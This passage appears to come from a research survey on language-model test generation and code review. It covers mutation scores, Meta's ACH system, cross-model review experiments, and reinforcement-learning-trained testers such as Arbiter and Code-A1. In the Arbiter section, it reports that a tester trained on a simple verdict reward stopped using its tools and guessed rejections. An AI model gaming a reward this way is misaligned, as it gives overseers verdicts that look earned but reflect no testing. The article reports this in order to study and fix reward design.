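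*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* examines 6,066 faulty programs written by five models. For each program, the researchers drew tests at random from a pool of model-written tests and kept those that raised the mutation score, until the suite scored as high as the whole pool. These suites triggered 32% of the faults on average. Suites built the same way for line coverage triggered 33%, and those for branch coverage 39%. The mutation suites did slightly better than the other two kinds on BigCodeBench, which supplied most of the faults, but much worse than the branch coverage suites on MBPP.

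The results don't establish the paper's conclusion that mutants don't couple with models' faults because models make different kinds of mistakes from people. The researchers kept only faults that at most a quarter of their tests triggered, and took the hardest one for each task. Human programmers' faults that are equally hard to trigger might go undetected just as often, but the experiment included none. The mutants also appear to have been made from the faulty programs themselves, which would put mutation testing at a disadvantage whether a model or a person had made the mistakes.

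The suites detected only 1% to 2% of the faults under every measure the researchers used to choose the tests, mostly because the expected outputs were wrong. A mutation score can't reveal wrong expected outputs when it counts a mutant as killed whenever its output differs from the original program's, as it did in this study. Rewriting the expected outputs from the task description raised the mutation-based suites' detection rate to only about 8% on average. The reported figures for the coverage-based suites didn't change, which is strange because better expected outputs should help any suite that triggers a fault.

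### Whether higher scores mean more bugs found

In two well-known studies of test suites that predate language models, suites with higher coverage or mutation scores found more faults, but much of the correlation disappeared when the researchers compared suites of equal size. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026), by the researchers who measured misguided tests, repeats the analysis on model-written tests.

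The study again used 11 models and 318 Java methods from Defects4J. Two of the models were tested both with and without reasoning. In the main experiment, the models were given the repaired version of each method. The table shows the correlation between bug detection and each score.

| Comparison | Mutation score | Branch coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Suites from all models mixed together | 0.48 | 0.39 |
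| Suites from a single model | below 0.4 | mostly below 0.2 |
| Average results of the 13 model settings | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The size of a suite made little difference here. Models that wrote more tests per method didn't reliably kill more mutants.

The mutation score is a good guide to which models write better tests, though with only 13 data points the true correlation could be from about 0.6 to 0.95. Branch coverage was just as good a guide and takes much less computation to measure.

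The middle row is more relevant to a model checking whether its own tests are good enough, and it shows a weak relationship. Even that row doesn't fully answer the question, because each model setting produced only one suite per method from the repaired code. The correlation therefore mainly shows whether a model's tests find the bug in the same methods where they score well, not whether the higher-scoring of two suites for the same method is more likely to find it.

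When the models wrote tests from the faulty version, coverage correlated only weakly with fault detection in all three comparisons. Zhao and colleagues did not calculate mutation scores for this condition, because they would have had to discard every test that exposed the fault. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that a mutation score can help a model find a fault already in its code.

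### High scores on suites that run

Mutation scores can still differ when coverage is the same. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026) had ten model configurations write tests for 100 Python classes, using four prompts. A class bundles data with the functions that act on it, so its tests must account for stored values that change between calls. Median line coverage was 100% for every combination of model and prompt, so it could not be used to rank them. With the researchers' own prompt, average mutation scores ranged from 90.2% to 96.2%, compared with 88.3% for human-written suites.

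These averages exclude suites that failed to run, and many failed. DeepSeek Reasoner had the highest score, 96.2%, but on only 7 of the 100 classes. GPT-5.2 with reasoning had the lowest, 90.2%, on 78 classes. If a suite that doesn't run counts as zero, DeepSeek Reasoner scores about 7%, GPT-5.2 about 70% and the human suites about 72%. This is one reason the paper doesn't claim that the models beat people.

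Most of Claude's failures occurred because the prompt capitalized the class's name incorrectly and the model copied the mistake, so they are weak evidence about its skill at testing.

One prompt told models to write tests that would fail if someone changed an operator or a constant, or inverted a condition. It produced the highest average score for seven of the ten configurations, but for most models the best and worst prompts were less than four points apart. The test suites it produced ran on only 49% of attempts, the lowest rate of any prompt, compared with 57% for the shortest prompt.

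Among the suites that ran, longer ones tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.39 between mutation score and lines of test code.

### Showing a model the mutants its tests missed

A surviving mutant also shows which fault a new test should detect. *Effective Test Generation Using Pre-trained Large Language Models and Mutation Testing* (Moradi Dakhel, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023) describes MuTAP, an early system built on this idea. The model writes some tests, and a conventional tool creates mutants and runs the tests on them. MuTAP then puts a surviving mutant in the prompt, tells the model that its tests can't detect the fault, and asks for one that can. It repeats this with other surviving mutants, then discards tests that don't raise the mutation score.

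In one example, a function checks whether one of three whole numbers is the sum of the other two. The model's first tests killed six of ten mutants. One surviving mutant had a broken check for the case where the middle number is the sum, and none of the tests covered that case. Given that mutant, the model wrote the missing test, and the final suite killed nine of the ten.

With Llama 2, MuTAP raised the number of mutants killed on HumanEval from 1,073 to 1,179 out of 1,260. The improvement carried over to real mistakes, as the tests caught 94.9% of 1,710 faulty programs written by students, up from 88.4%.

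However, the tests for the student programs came from correct reference solutions, and MuTAP depends on the program being correct. Before creating any mutants, it runs the program on each test input and replaces any expected output that differs from the program's output. If the program is correct, this corrects the model's arithmetic errors. On the faulty program in the running example, it would change the correct test "[3, 5, 5] gives 3" to the incorrect "[3, 5, 5] gives 5".

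MuTAP's mutants come from fixed rules and are often easy to kill. Kiele and colleagues had five models write mutants instead. Each model saw the task, a correct solution and the existing tests, and had to introduce a bug that those tests would miss. The researchers then used a much larger set of tests to confirm that each surviving mutant was faulty. On HumanEval, 87.7% of the attempts produced a confirmed fault that the existing tests missed. The rate was 12.2% when the models could not see the tests, and 4.4% for mutants from a rule-based tool. Models are evidently good at spotting what a small set of tests leaves out, at least when they start from a correct solution.

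### Meta's system

Meta has used a similar method on its own products. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ACH, which targets one kind of bug at a time. Meta used it for privacy, starting from descriptions of past privacy bugs. ACH prompts a model to plant a similar bug in a class, then to judge whether the mutant always behaves like the original. If it doesn't, ACH prompts for a test that tells them apart. ACH keeps a test only if it consistently passes on the current code and catches a planted bug that no existing test catches.

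The researchers ran ACH on 10,795 classes from apps and devices including Messenger, WhatsApp and Instagram. It produced 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests. The system classified 4,660 of them as non-equivalent and wrote 571 tests. Almost half of these tests, 277, added no line coverage, so a tool that kept only tests that add coverage would have discarded them.

Equivalent mutants were common but often easy to recognize. A quarter of the 9,095 mutants were textually identical to the original. Of 381 others that the researchers checked by hand, 93 differed only by an added comment, one of which described a bug that wasn't there. Such comments led to errors by the model that judged equivalence, and it found only 47% of the equivalent mutants. After the researchers added a step that strips new comments and discards identical copies, the combined system found 96%, and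 95% of the mutants it rejected were equivalent.

In trials at WhatsApp and Messenger, engineers reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73%. They accepted 90% at Messenger but only a little over half at WhatsApp, perhaps because the teams had different standards. Of the tests they rated for privacy, the engineers judged only 36% to be possibly or definitely relevant. They often accepted others for covering an awkward case or untested code. Acceptance shows that engineers considered a test worth keeping, but not that it later caught a bug.

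*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), a paper from Meta, calls these hardening tests because they protect working code against later changes. They have to pass on the current code, so they can't expose a privacy bug it already has.

### Mutants of the previous version

Meta's next system, described in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026), looks for bugs in a change before it goes live. It reverses the usual requirement by looking for tests that pass on the old version of the code but fail on the new one. A model reads the proposed change and its summary, infers what the change is for and lists ways it could go wrong. It then builds each mistake into a mutant of the old version and writes tests that kill the mutants. The system runs those tests on the new version.

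This avoids part of the problem with mutating faulty code, because the old version shows what the expected behavior is. If an earlier version of the running example removed duplicates and a rewrite stopped doing so, the test "[3, 5, 5] gives 3" would pass on the old version and fail on the new one.

A test may fail on a code change only because the change did what its author intended. The system uses fixed rules and other models to filter out likely false alarms, and someone then has to ask the engineer about the rest. Over about six weeks in 2025, the researchers contacted 41 engineers about failed tests. Eight confirmed a real bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. The other engineers usually needed only a few minutes to dismiss the report.

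The method works only for behavior the old version already got right. A model that writes a new function from a description has no earlier version to compare it with.

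## Whether a second model finds more

Many developers now have one model write a program and a different model check it. The usual argument is that a model misses its own mistakes and another model will miss different ones, so the two together should catch more than the first model could by trying again.

Each part of the argument can be true or false separately. A model may be at least as good at finding its own faults as anyone else's, and a second model may help only because it is a better tester. Two models may well miss different faults, but so do two attempts by the same model. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the same work repeatedly in fresh sessions, and two of its reviews typically shared only about half of their findings.

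### Every author against every tester

An experiment that could settle the matter would fill in a table with a row for each tester and a column for each author. Several models solve the same tasks, and the researchers keep the faulty programs. In fresh sessions, each model then writes the same number of tests for every faulty program, including its own. Each cell holds h(T, P), the share of author P's faulty programs that tester T breaks. A simple model of the cells is

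h(T, P) = overall average + skill of T + ease of P's faults − penalty if T = P.

In a complete table, every model appears once on the diagonal, where it tests its own work, and equally often in the other cells as tester and as author. Testers' skill and the ease of breaking authors' programs therefore add the same amount to the diagonal average as to the off-diagonal average. Subtracting the diagonal average from the off-diagonal average leaves the penalty for testing one's own work. This additive model is only an approximation, because if a tester breaks 98% of everyone's programs, its success rate can hardly vary between authors.

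The researchers can't tell from these rates whether testers miss different faults, so they also have to record which faults each tester finds. Each tester has to test the programs twice, to show what a second attempt by the same model would add. The set also has to include correct programs so that false alarms can be counted.

Coding style can also distort the results when testers judge code instead of trying to break it. Barkhordar and Thapa had Claude Haiku 4.5 choose between two programs, only one of which had a docstring (a short description inside the code). Claude picked the documented program 84% of the time, and still did so 76% of the time when other models had written both programs. After the researchers standardized the code, they no longer detected any preference by Claude for its own work.

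Comparing averages without a balanced table can mislead. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models judge answers to mathematical, logical and factual questions. Models gained the least from checking their own answers and the most from checking those of other model families. The gain was the share of accepted answers that were right, minus the share of all answers that were right. Checking a model that is right 90% of the time can therefore yield a gain of at most 10 points, while checking one that is right 30% of the time can yield up to 70. Other models' answers are often less accurate than a strong model's own, so it could gain more from checking them even if it had no blind spot for its own errors.

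Lu and colleagues also found that models accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. This could be because the models share misunderstandings, or because capable models resemble one another and make subtler mistakes.

### Four models test one another's repairs

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, report a complete table for four models. The models repaired small programs whose behavior had changed after an upgrade to Python, Node.js or SQLite. In one case, a value that used to print as "Priority.HIGH" printed as "3". Each model read the release note, wrote up to three test inputs, and then built its repairs from a menu of documented code fragments. The expected outputs came from running the old program on the old version.

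GPT-OSS-20B's own tests let through 34% of its wrong repairs, while tests by GPT-5.6 Luna let through 8%. The gap may reflect a blind spot, as Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that misreads a release note tends to write tests that agree with the misreading. But Luna was also the stronger model and wrote usable tests for more of the tasks, which could also explain the gap.

The table includes only the 21 tasks for which every model had written a usable test, which removes the second difference. It shows the share of wrong repairs that each set of tests let through, so lower is better. Results in bold are for a model testing its own repairs.

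| Tests written by | Luna's repairs | Qwen3-8B's repairs | GPT-OSS-20B's repairs | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | **0%** | 15.7% | 12.5% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.0% | **14.3%** | 17.9% | 10.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.0% | 25.7% | **26.8%** | 2.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 40.0% | 15.7% | 21.4% | **23.4%** |

On average, models let through 16.1% of their own wrong repairs and 18.7% of other models', so overall there is no sign that they are worse at checking their own. This result depends heavily on Luna, which caught all of its own wrong repairs. The other three models let through an average of 21.5% of their own and 15.6% of one another's, a difference of about six percentage points.

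Neither result is reliable. Each author contributed only 30 to 70 wrong repairs, often several on the same task. Luna also wrote a second set of tests from the same prompt in a separate session, and that set let through 2.9% of Qwen3-8B's wrong repairs, compared with 15.7% for the original set. This difference between two attempts by the same model is larger than the penalty the table is supposed to measure.

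The models also chose only the inputs, and the expected outputs came from the old program. The table therefore can't show what happens when a program and the expected output in its test are based on the same misreading, which is where one would most expect a penalty.

Property-based tests depend on what the tester believes about the task. In *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, Holloway, Wang and colleagues used them on programs that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 wrote for HumanEval and MBPP+ (MBPP with more official tests). Between 2.8% and 15.3% of the programs that had passed their unit tests failed a model-written property. On MBPP+, 3.6% to 7.4% failed one even though they had also passed the private tests. The researchers also had the models take turns as tester, and concluded that these rates did not result from models testing their own code. This is consistent with the Property-Generated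 Solver, where there was little or no penalty when two models exchanged the role of tester.

But a property can be wrong, so a failure doesn't always mean that a test found a bug in the solution. When Holloway and colleagues audited the failures by hand, 26% exposed bugs in the benchmarks' reference solutions. An experiment that treated those solutions as correct would have counted correct tests as false alarms. The 26% figure doesn't show how many of the other failures came from wrong properties.

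A model might also find a fault in its own work but resist fixing it. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested this on written text, where a program could check whether a draft followed instructions. Models from four families rejected corrections known to be valid about as often when they had written the draft as when they saw it for the first time. The experiment was too small to rule out a difference of less than about 13 percentage points.

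### Claude and GPT review each other

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model wrote solutions to 116 medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems, then reviewed its own drafts and the other model's. The reviewer could not run anything and had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected one.

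| Author | Reviewer | Faulty drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | – | – | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | – | – | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% |

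Outside review produced more correct programs than self-review for GPT-5.5's drafts, but not overall. Across both models' drafts, outside review produced 200 correct programs and self-review produced 204. No combination did better than Claude working alone.

Counting repairs gives a slightly different answer. Claude repaired 79% of GPT-5.5's faulty drafts and GPT-5.5 repaired 64% of them, while each model repaired 30% of Claude's. By the four-cell formula, that is a penalty of 15 points shared between the two models. But Claude had left only ten faulty drafts, so one or two different outcomes could erase the penalty. Some repairs also didn't involve finding a bug. In one case, Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the scoring program from reading GPT-5.5's answer.

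Xiang and colleagues suspect that Claude gained nothing from reviewing its own work because it had already checked it while writing. Claude took 86 seconds per problem, while GPT-5.5 took 39. Lu and colleagues explain their own results similarly. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1% to 2% of answers from two older model families, which gained more from checking themselves.

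This would give outside testers an advantage even if models were no worse at finding faults in their own work than in other models' work, because the faults that remain after a model checks its own work are the ones it tends to miss.

### One outside review against a second try

*When Does a Second Model Help?* compares a review by a different model with a second review by the same model. In the earlier experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had reviewed 30 programs, documents and scripts containing 150 planted errors. Song gave the same material to GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh Claude reviews found 42.7%. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

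GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Alone, it found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. On the 29 items where Song could compare two GPT-5.4 reviews with the mixed pair, the GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be chance.

The two models found partly different errors. Together they found 85, of which only 35 were found by both. If their misses had been unrelated, the pair would have found about 96. They missed many of the same errors, as the work of Eckhardt and Lee and of Kim and colleagues would suggest. A third reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found only two errors that the pair had missed.

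The case is even weaker for code. With the same prompt, a single Claude review had an F1 score of 40.7% on the programs, and a GPT-5.4 review scored 29.8%. On the technical tutorials, GPT-5.4 did better, scoring 40.7% to Claude's 24.5%. Song didn't test whether chance could explain these differences.

The experiment has several other limitations:

- Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 30 items and, according to Song's logs, planted the errors too. An error that a model inserts on request isn't one that it made without noticing.
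- The 56.7% comes from a favourable combination of runs. Other mixed pairs found as little as 44.7%, and other pairs of Claude reviews as little as 30.0%.
- The scoring program matched findings to errors partly by Korean keywords. In the run behind the main comparison, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, so they may have received too little credit.
- Song excluded 14 failed sessions by the outside models, in addition to the Claude run whose records were suspect.

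Song repeated the comparison on published data from another benchmark, where a review by a different company's model replaced the second self-review. The mixed pair did only half a point better than two self-reviews, which could easily be chance.

### Reviewers from the same company

CrossAudit, the system that Dong studied, does not run if the author and the reviewer are known to come from the same company. Dong turned this rule off for part of the study so that two Claude models could join GPT-5.6 Terra in reviewing the faulty programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5. Each reviewer read every program eight times, and a program counted as flagged if the reviewer reported a problem in at least one reading. The table compares Terra with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than Haiku 4.5.

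| Reviewer | Findings that count | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Serious ones | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Serious ones | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | All | 34.5% | 19.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All | 59.1% | 34.0% |

The reviewer from the other company caught far more faulty programs than Sonnet if only serious findings count, but Sonnet caught more if all findings do. Sonnet apparently reported a problem in many programs but rarely rated it serious enough to block them. Counting all findings, both reviewers flagged faulty programs about 1.8 times as often as correct ones, so neither was clearly better at telling the two kinds of program apart.

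The eight readings also weren't comparable because Sonnet ran at temperature 0, which made its readings nearly identical. Terra's readings varied, so they had more chance to add something new. After one reading, Terra's lead on serious findings was 10 points instead of 26.

Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 12.7 percentage points fewer of its own faulty programs than Terra did. Haiku may have a blind spot for its own mistakes, but it also checked work it hadn't written poorly. When Dong had both models check tables of scientific data from public sources, Haiku flagged 67 of 140 clean tables and Terra flagged 4. In at least 48 of those 67 cases, Haiku made a claim that the file plainly contradicted, such as giving the wrong number of rows.

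The instructions mattered about as much as the choice of reviewer. Adding one sentence that told a reviewer to look for what the visible tests don't cover raised the number of faulty programs flagged in a single reading from 10 of 56 to 25. Flags on correct programs seemed to rise too, but that increase was smaller and less certain.

### A weaker but different tester

In principle, adding a weak tester can help more than adding a strong one. Suppose half of all faults are easy and half are hard, and the first tester finds 80% of the easy ones and none of the hard ones, or 40% overall. A second attempt by the same tester raises the total to 48%. Adding a stronger tester instead, which finds 95% of the easy faults but still none of the hard ones, raises it to 49.5%. Adding a tester that finds only 20% of faults, easy and hard alike, raises it to 52%.

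There is little evidence for such a tester. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest outside reviewer in Song's experiment, scored 24% to 27%, against 28.6% for a fresh review by Claude. But these are scores for single reviews, and they don't show how many errors Gemini would have found that Claude missed. In the experiment with four testers, every weaker model let through at least 20% of Luna's wrong repairs. Luna's own tests let through none, so a different tester could not have caught any more.

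False alarms can also cancel out the gains from a weak tester. GPT-5.5 fixed 30% of Claude's faulty drafts and broke 12% of the correct ones. At those rates, its review would fix more drafts than it broke only if fewer than about 71% of the drafts were correct, and 91% of Claude's were. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method with one that failed. The setup probably made this worse, since the reviewer had to return a whole program without running it. If it had to supply a failing test first, the author could check the test's answer before changing any code.

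Other reviewers make the same kind of mistake. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that the five models it evaluated often judged correct code to violate its requirements. Combining reviews increases the number of false alarms as well as the number of faults found. In Dong's study, twenty readings by three groups of models caught 48% of the faulty programs but also flagged 36% of the correct ones.

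Discarding doubtful tests can make results worse. Chen and colleagues had the tester mark inputs for which the old program's output might no longer be right, then tried leaving those inputs out. In the main experiment, this prevented no false alarms and raised the share of all possible wrong repairs that got through from 7.0% to 15.7%. Many of the marked inputs were the ones that exposed the change.

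Reviewers that can see one another's conclusions may not be independent either. *When Does a Second Model Help?* describes an earlier pilot in which one model acted in turn as worker, verifier and director. In the later roles, the model could see its conclusions from the earlier ones and merely agreed with them. This is weak evidence, because Song doesn't rely on the conclusions of the pilot's report.

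The quality of a single test can matter more than which model writes it. For each upgrade task, Chen and colleagues wrote one test input based on the release note and kept it only if the unrepaired program failed on it. With ordinary tests alone, a wrong repair was accepted in 98 of Qwen3-8B's 456 attempts. Adding the model's own tests reduced this to 80, and adding the researchers' single input reduced it to 24. A model could apply the same rule to its own tests whenever it has an old version of the program that is known to be broken.

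## Training a model to break solutions

Most of the testers described so far were general-purpose models prompted to write tests. Researchers can also train a model specifically to write tests, usually by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts, a program gives each one a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The model learns whatever raises the reward, which may not be good testing.

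### Imitation and the first rewards

In *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) trained a tester called UTGen by imitation. They took programs that were very likely correct, had a model add bugs, and kept the inputs for which the two versions gave different outputs. The original program supplied the expected outputs. Models trained on these tests detected the fault 7.59 percentage points more often than models that were only prompted.

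Prasad and colleagues assumed that some of UTGen's tests would still be wrong, so their debugging system works out each expected output eight times and takes the most common answer. If no answer has enough votes, it drops the test. Voting can correct an occasional calculation error, but not a misreading that recurs across attempts. The system keeps a repair only if the program then passes more of the generated tests. On 170 programs with subtle faults, Qwen2.5 7B's repair rate was 12.9 percentage points higher with this system than without tests.

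In ATGen, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *ATGen*, replaced imitation with a reward. The tester earns something for a correct expected output, and more if the faulty program also fails the test. They compared several rewards:

| Reward given for | Expected output right | Input triggers the fault | Test detects the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs and triggering inputs, separately | 44.7% | 62.6% | 30.1% |
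| Only tests that detect the fault | 67.7% | 47.5% | 29.7% |
| All of these | 65.6% | 47.1% | 30.3% |

When the reward counted triggering inputs separately, the model found more of them but got more of the answers wrong. Detection stayed near 30% whatever the reward. The reward doesn't make it easier to work out the right answers for triggering inputs.

ATGen then makes the programs harder to break. When the tester can already break a program, GPT-4o-mini writes other solutions to the same problem until one passes the tester's test but fails an official one. Li and colleagues wanted mistakes that models make naturally, so they didn't ask for deliberate bugs.

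Qwen2.5-7B detected 14.4% of the faults before training, 34.0% after reinforcement learning on a fixed set of programs, and 37.0% with the harder programs. The reward accounts for most of the gain, although the paper presents the adversarial part as its main advance. The last 3-point gain could be chance, since the test had 911 programs. UTGen scored 16.2% on the same programs, but ATGen, unlike UTGen, had trained on bugs from the same source as the test.

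### What Arbiter gets rewarded for

Arbiter, which Deng and colleagues introduced in October 2026, has a harder task because it isn't told whether the program is faulty. It starts from the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It receives a task statement and one program, and can run code in a sandbox up to 30 times within half an hour. It has no access to the official tests, the reference solution or the validator. It then submits a verdict and a short diagnosis. If it flags a possible fault, it usually also submits a generator for an input that should break the program.

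The training set has 20,000 programs that models wrote for 6,145 contest problems. 85% of the programs fail the official tests, but nearly half of those score at least 76 out of 100, which means many of the bugs are subtle. The model being trained judges each program sixteen times, and training favors the attempts that score above the average of the sixteen.

Deng and colleagues tried the simplest reward, which is given for a correct verdict. The reward rose during training, but accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The model had mostly stopped testing. Its average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 to below one, and the share of attempts with no tool calls rose from 45% to over 70%. Rejecting every training program would be right 85% of the time, so the model probably learned to guess.

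The final reward therefore gives most of the credit for a rejection to the input:

| What the attempt achieves on a faulty program | Reward added |
|---|---|
| Rejects the program | 0.05 |
| Submits a generator that runs | 0.05 |
| The generated input is valid | 0.10 |
| The input breaks the program | 0.75 |
| Names the right kind of failure | 0.05 |

Accepting a correct program earns the full 1.00, because no input can prove a program is correct. The small rewards help early in training, when the model rarely breaks anything. Breaking a program that had passed the official tests earns a bonus of 0.10. The diagnosis earns nothing, since no program can check it, but the model loses 0.05 if the diagnosis is too long.

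Under this schedule, a model that has failed to find a breaking input earns more by accepting the program unless it puts the chance of a fault above roughly 80%. At 70%, for example, accepting would earn 0.30 on average, while rejecting with a harmless input would earn less than 0.20. An acceptance from Arbiter therefore doesn't mean that the program is probably correct.

Deng and colleagues tried a penalty of 0.5 for accepting a faulty program. On hard problems, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 78% to 81%, but the share of correct programs that the model accepted fell from 77% to 63%. They left the penalty out.

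They also had to limit the length of the model's answers, because otherwise more than a quarter of the attempts eventually ran out of time. A constant penalty for long answers solved that but lowered hack success from 62.3% to 59.1%, so they switched the penalty on and off.

### What the training changed

Without tools, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B broke 16.1% of the faulty programs in the two benchmarks. It broke 40.6% with the sandbox and 62.7% after training. On USACO-Judge, the set that includes correct programs, its verdicts were right 71.4% of the time with the sandbox and 87.4% after training.

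Arbiter improved partly because it attacked more of the faulty programs than the untrained model did, by 8 to 23 points depending on the set. But its valid inputs also broke the program more often, by 7 to 13 points, and it accepted more of the correct programs, 67% against 61% on the hard tier. GPT-5.5 still broke more programs without a sandbox (81.5%), but it cost about 29 cents per program, while Arbiter's output costs less than half a cent.

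A similar reward can guide a tester without changing the model's weights. *Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) scores an attacking agent on how many of its inputs are valid, how many break the program and how severe the failures are. These scores update a stored record of which attacks suit which problems. With GPT-5.4, the whole system solved 82.4% of CodeContests problems, up from 40.0% in a single pass. The system also plans, repairs and writes ordinary tests, so the figure doesn't isolate the attacker's contribution.

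### Repairs with Arbiter's help

Deng and colleagues had two models revise their own programs for 30 USACO problems, up to eight times each. Arbiter reviewed each version, and the model submitted the first one that Arbiter accepted, or the last one if it accepted none. The table gives average scores out of 100 for that single submission.

| | Qwen3.6, Silver | Qwen3.6, Gold | Qwen3.6, hardest | GPT-OSS-120B, Silver | GPT-OSS-120B, Gold | GPT-OSS-120B, hardest |
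|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 69.5 | 52.4 | 9.5 | 73.8 | 62.8 | 12.8 |
| Revised without feedback | 52.4 | 38.9 | 5.8 | 88.1 | 75.9 | 21.8 |
| With verdict and breaking input | 90.1 | 62.4 | 6.4 | 95.8 | 84.0 | 26.3 |
| With verdict and diagnosis | 95.6 | 66.4 | 12.3 | 93.3 | 85.0 | 32.8 |

The first three columns come closest to self-testing. Qwen3.6 made its own programs worse without feedback but improved them when given reviews from Arbiter, the same model after training. The improvement on the Silver problems was 26 points.

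The diagnosis usually helped more than the breaking input, and giving the model both was no better than giving it the diagnosis alone. Counterexamples may still help with repair, because the model received only the generator's source code, without the right answer for the input, and had to work out what had gone wrong.

Rewarding the input seems to have produced good diagnoses anyway. Three competitive programmers judged 83% of 400 diagnoses correct. When the program compiled and Arbiter supplied an input, the input broke the program for 72% of the diagnoses judged correct and 10% of the others.

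On the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, GPT-OSS-120B's expected score rose from 240 to 385 out of 600 after it revised its programs using Arbiter's reviews. The gold-medal threshold was 361. With feedback from the official judge instead, the model reached 335. Both methods stayed within the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, but each query to the judge used up a submission and Arbiter's reviews used none. The model could therefore start from 50 programs for each problem or part of one with Arbiter, compared with ten per problem with the judge. The 50-point gap reflects this difference in starting programs as well as the quality of the feedback.

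Arbiter can also choose among finished programs. In pools of 64 programs for LiveCodeBench problems, a choice based on eight Arbiter reviews was right 84.6% of the time, compared with 66.2% for a random choice. Perfect selection would be right 86.3% of the time. CodeT, which uses tests from an untrained model, has a published figure of 70.5% on similar pools, though with a different amount of computation.

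### Two models with opposite rewards

Arbiter trains on a fixed set of programs. In Code-A1, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, train the author and the tester together, starting from two copies of one model. For each task:

1. The author model writes eight programs.
2. The tester model reads the task and each program, and writes eight sets of five tests for it.
3. The system runs every test input through a reference solution. It discards duplicates and inputs that crash the reference, and replaces wrong expected outputs with right ones.
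4. Each program runs on the new tests and on the "Mistake Book", a store of tests that earlier programs for the task failed.

Write N for the program's pass rate on the new tests and H for its pass rate on the Mistake Book. The author's reward is the average of the two, (H + N)/2. The tester's reward is

½ × (share of its tests that were valid and correct) + ½ × (H − N + 1)/2.

The second half grows when the new tests are harder for the program than the stored ones. If a program passes 80% of the stored tests and 40% of the new ones, and 60% of the new tests were correct as written, the author earns 0.60 and the tester 0.65.

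One task was to find every distinct set of three numbers from a list that add up to a given total. The author's program could report the same set twice, but it passed the human-written tests and the tests the tester wrote before training. After training, the tester wrote inputs such as [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1], which expose the fault.

Wang and colleagues compared this with training on human-written tests and with a single model that played both roles. The code scores are averages over three benchmarks. Each tester score is the share of correct tests multiplied by the mutation score.

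| Model size | Code, untrained | Code, human-written tests | Code, one model in both roles | Code, two models | Tester, one model in both roles | Tester, two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 51.2 | 56.2 | 55.9 | 57.0 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| 3 billion | 60.8 | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.2 | 15.1 | 15.3 |
| 7 billion | 68.4 | 70.4 | 70.4 | 70.7 | 19.5 | 19.7 |

Using two models gave the best results every time, but the lead over using one model was at most 1.5 points, and almost zero when the models acted as testers. Another training run might change the order.

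Training against a tester that keeps changing may not be essential either. Wang and colleagues trained a new author on a fixed set of tests from the finished 1.5-billion-parameter tester. The new author scored 56.8, compared with 57.0 for the author trained against the changing tester. However, the finished tester gained its skill by competing with the earlier author.

### One model in two roles, without expected outputs

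*ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026) avoids wrong expected outputs by not asking the model for any. The model writes sixteen programs for a task, then switches roles and writes sixteen inputs. The system runs every program on every input and records only whether the program finishes or fails, for example by crashing or running forever.

An input counts as good if some programs fail on it and others finish, and as bad if all of them finish. If every program fails, the system discards the input, because it is probably invalid. Training makes good inputs more likely and bad ones less likely, with a penalty for length. To learn to write better solutions, the model trains on its own best programs, at most two per task. After five rounds, Qwen3-4B solved 46.7% of held-out CodeContests problems on the first try, up from 41.7%, and 37.5% of LiveCodeBench problems, up from 32.4%. Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.1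 points on CodeContests and 8.5 on LiveCodeBench.

The method can't reward an input that exposes a wrong answer. In the running example, the faulty program returns 5 for [3, 5, 5] and finishes normally, so the input gets no reward. The list [7] would count as good if some of the other programs handled it.

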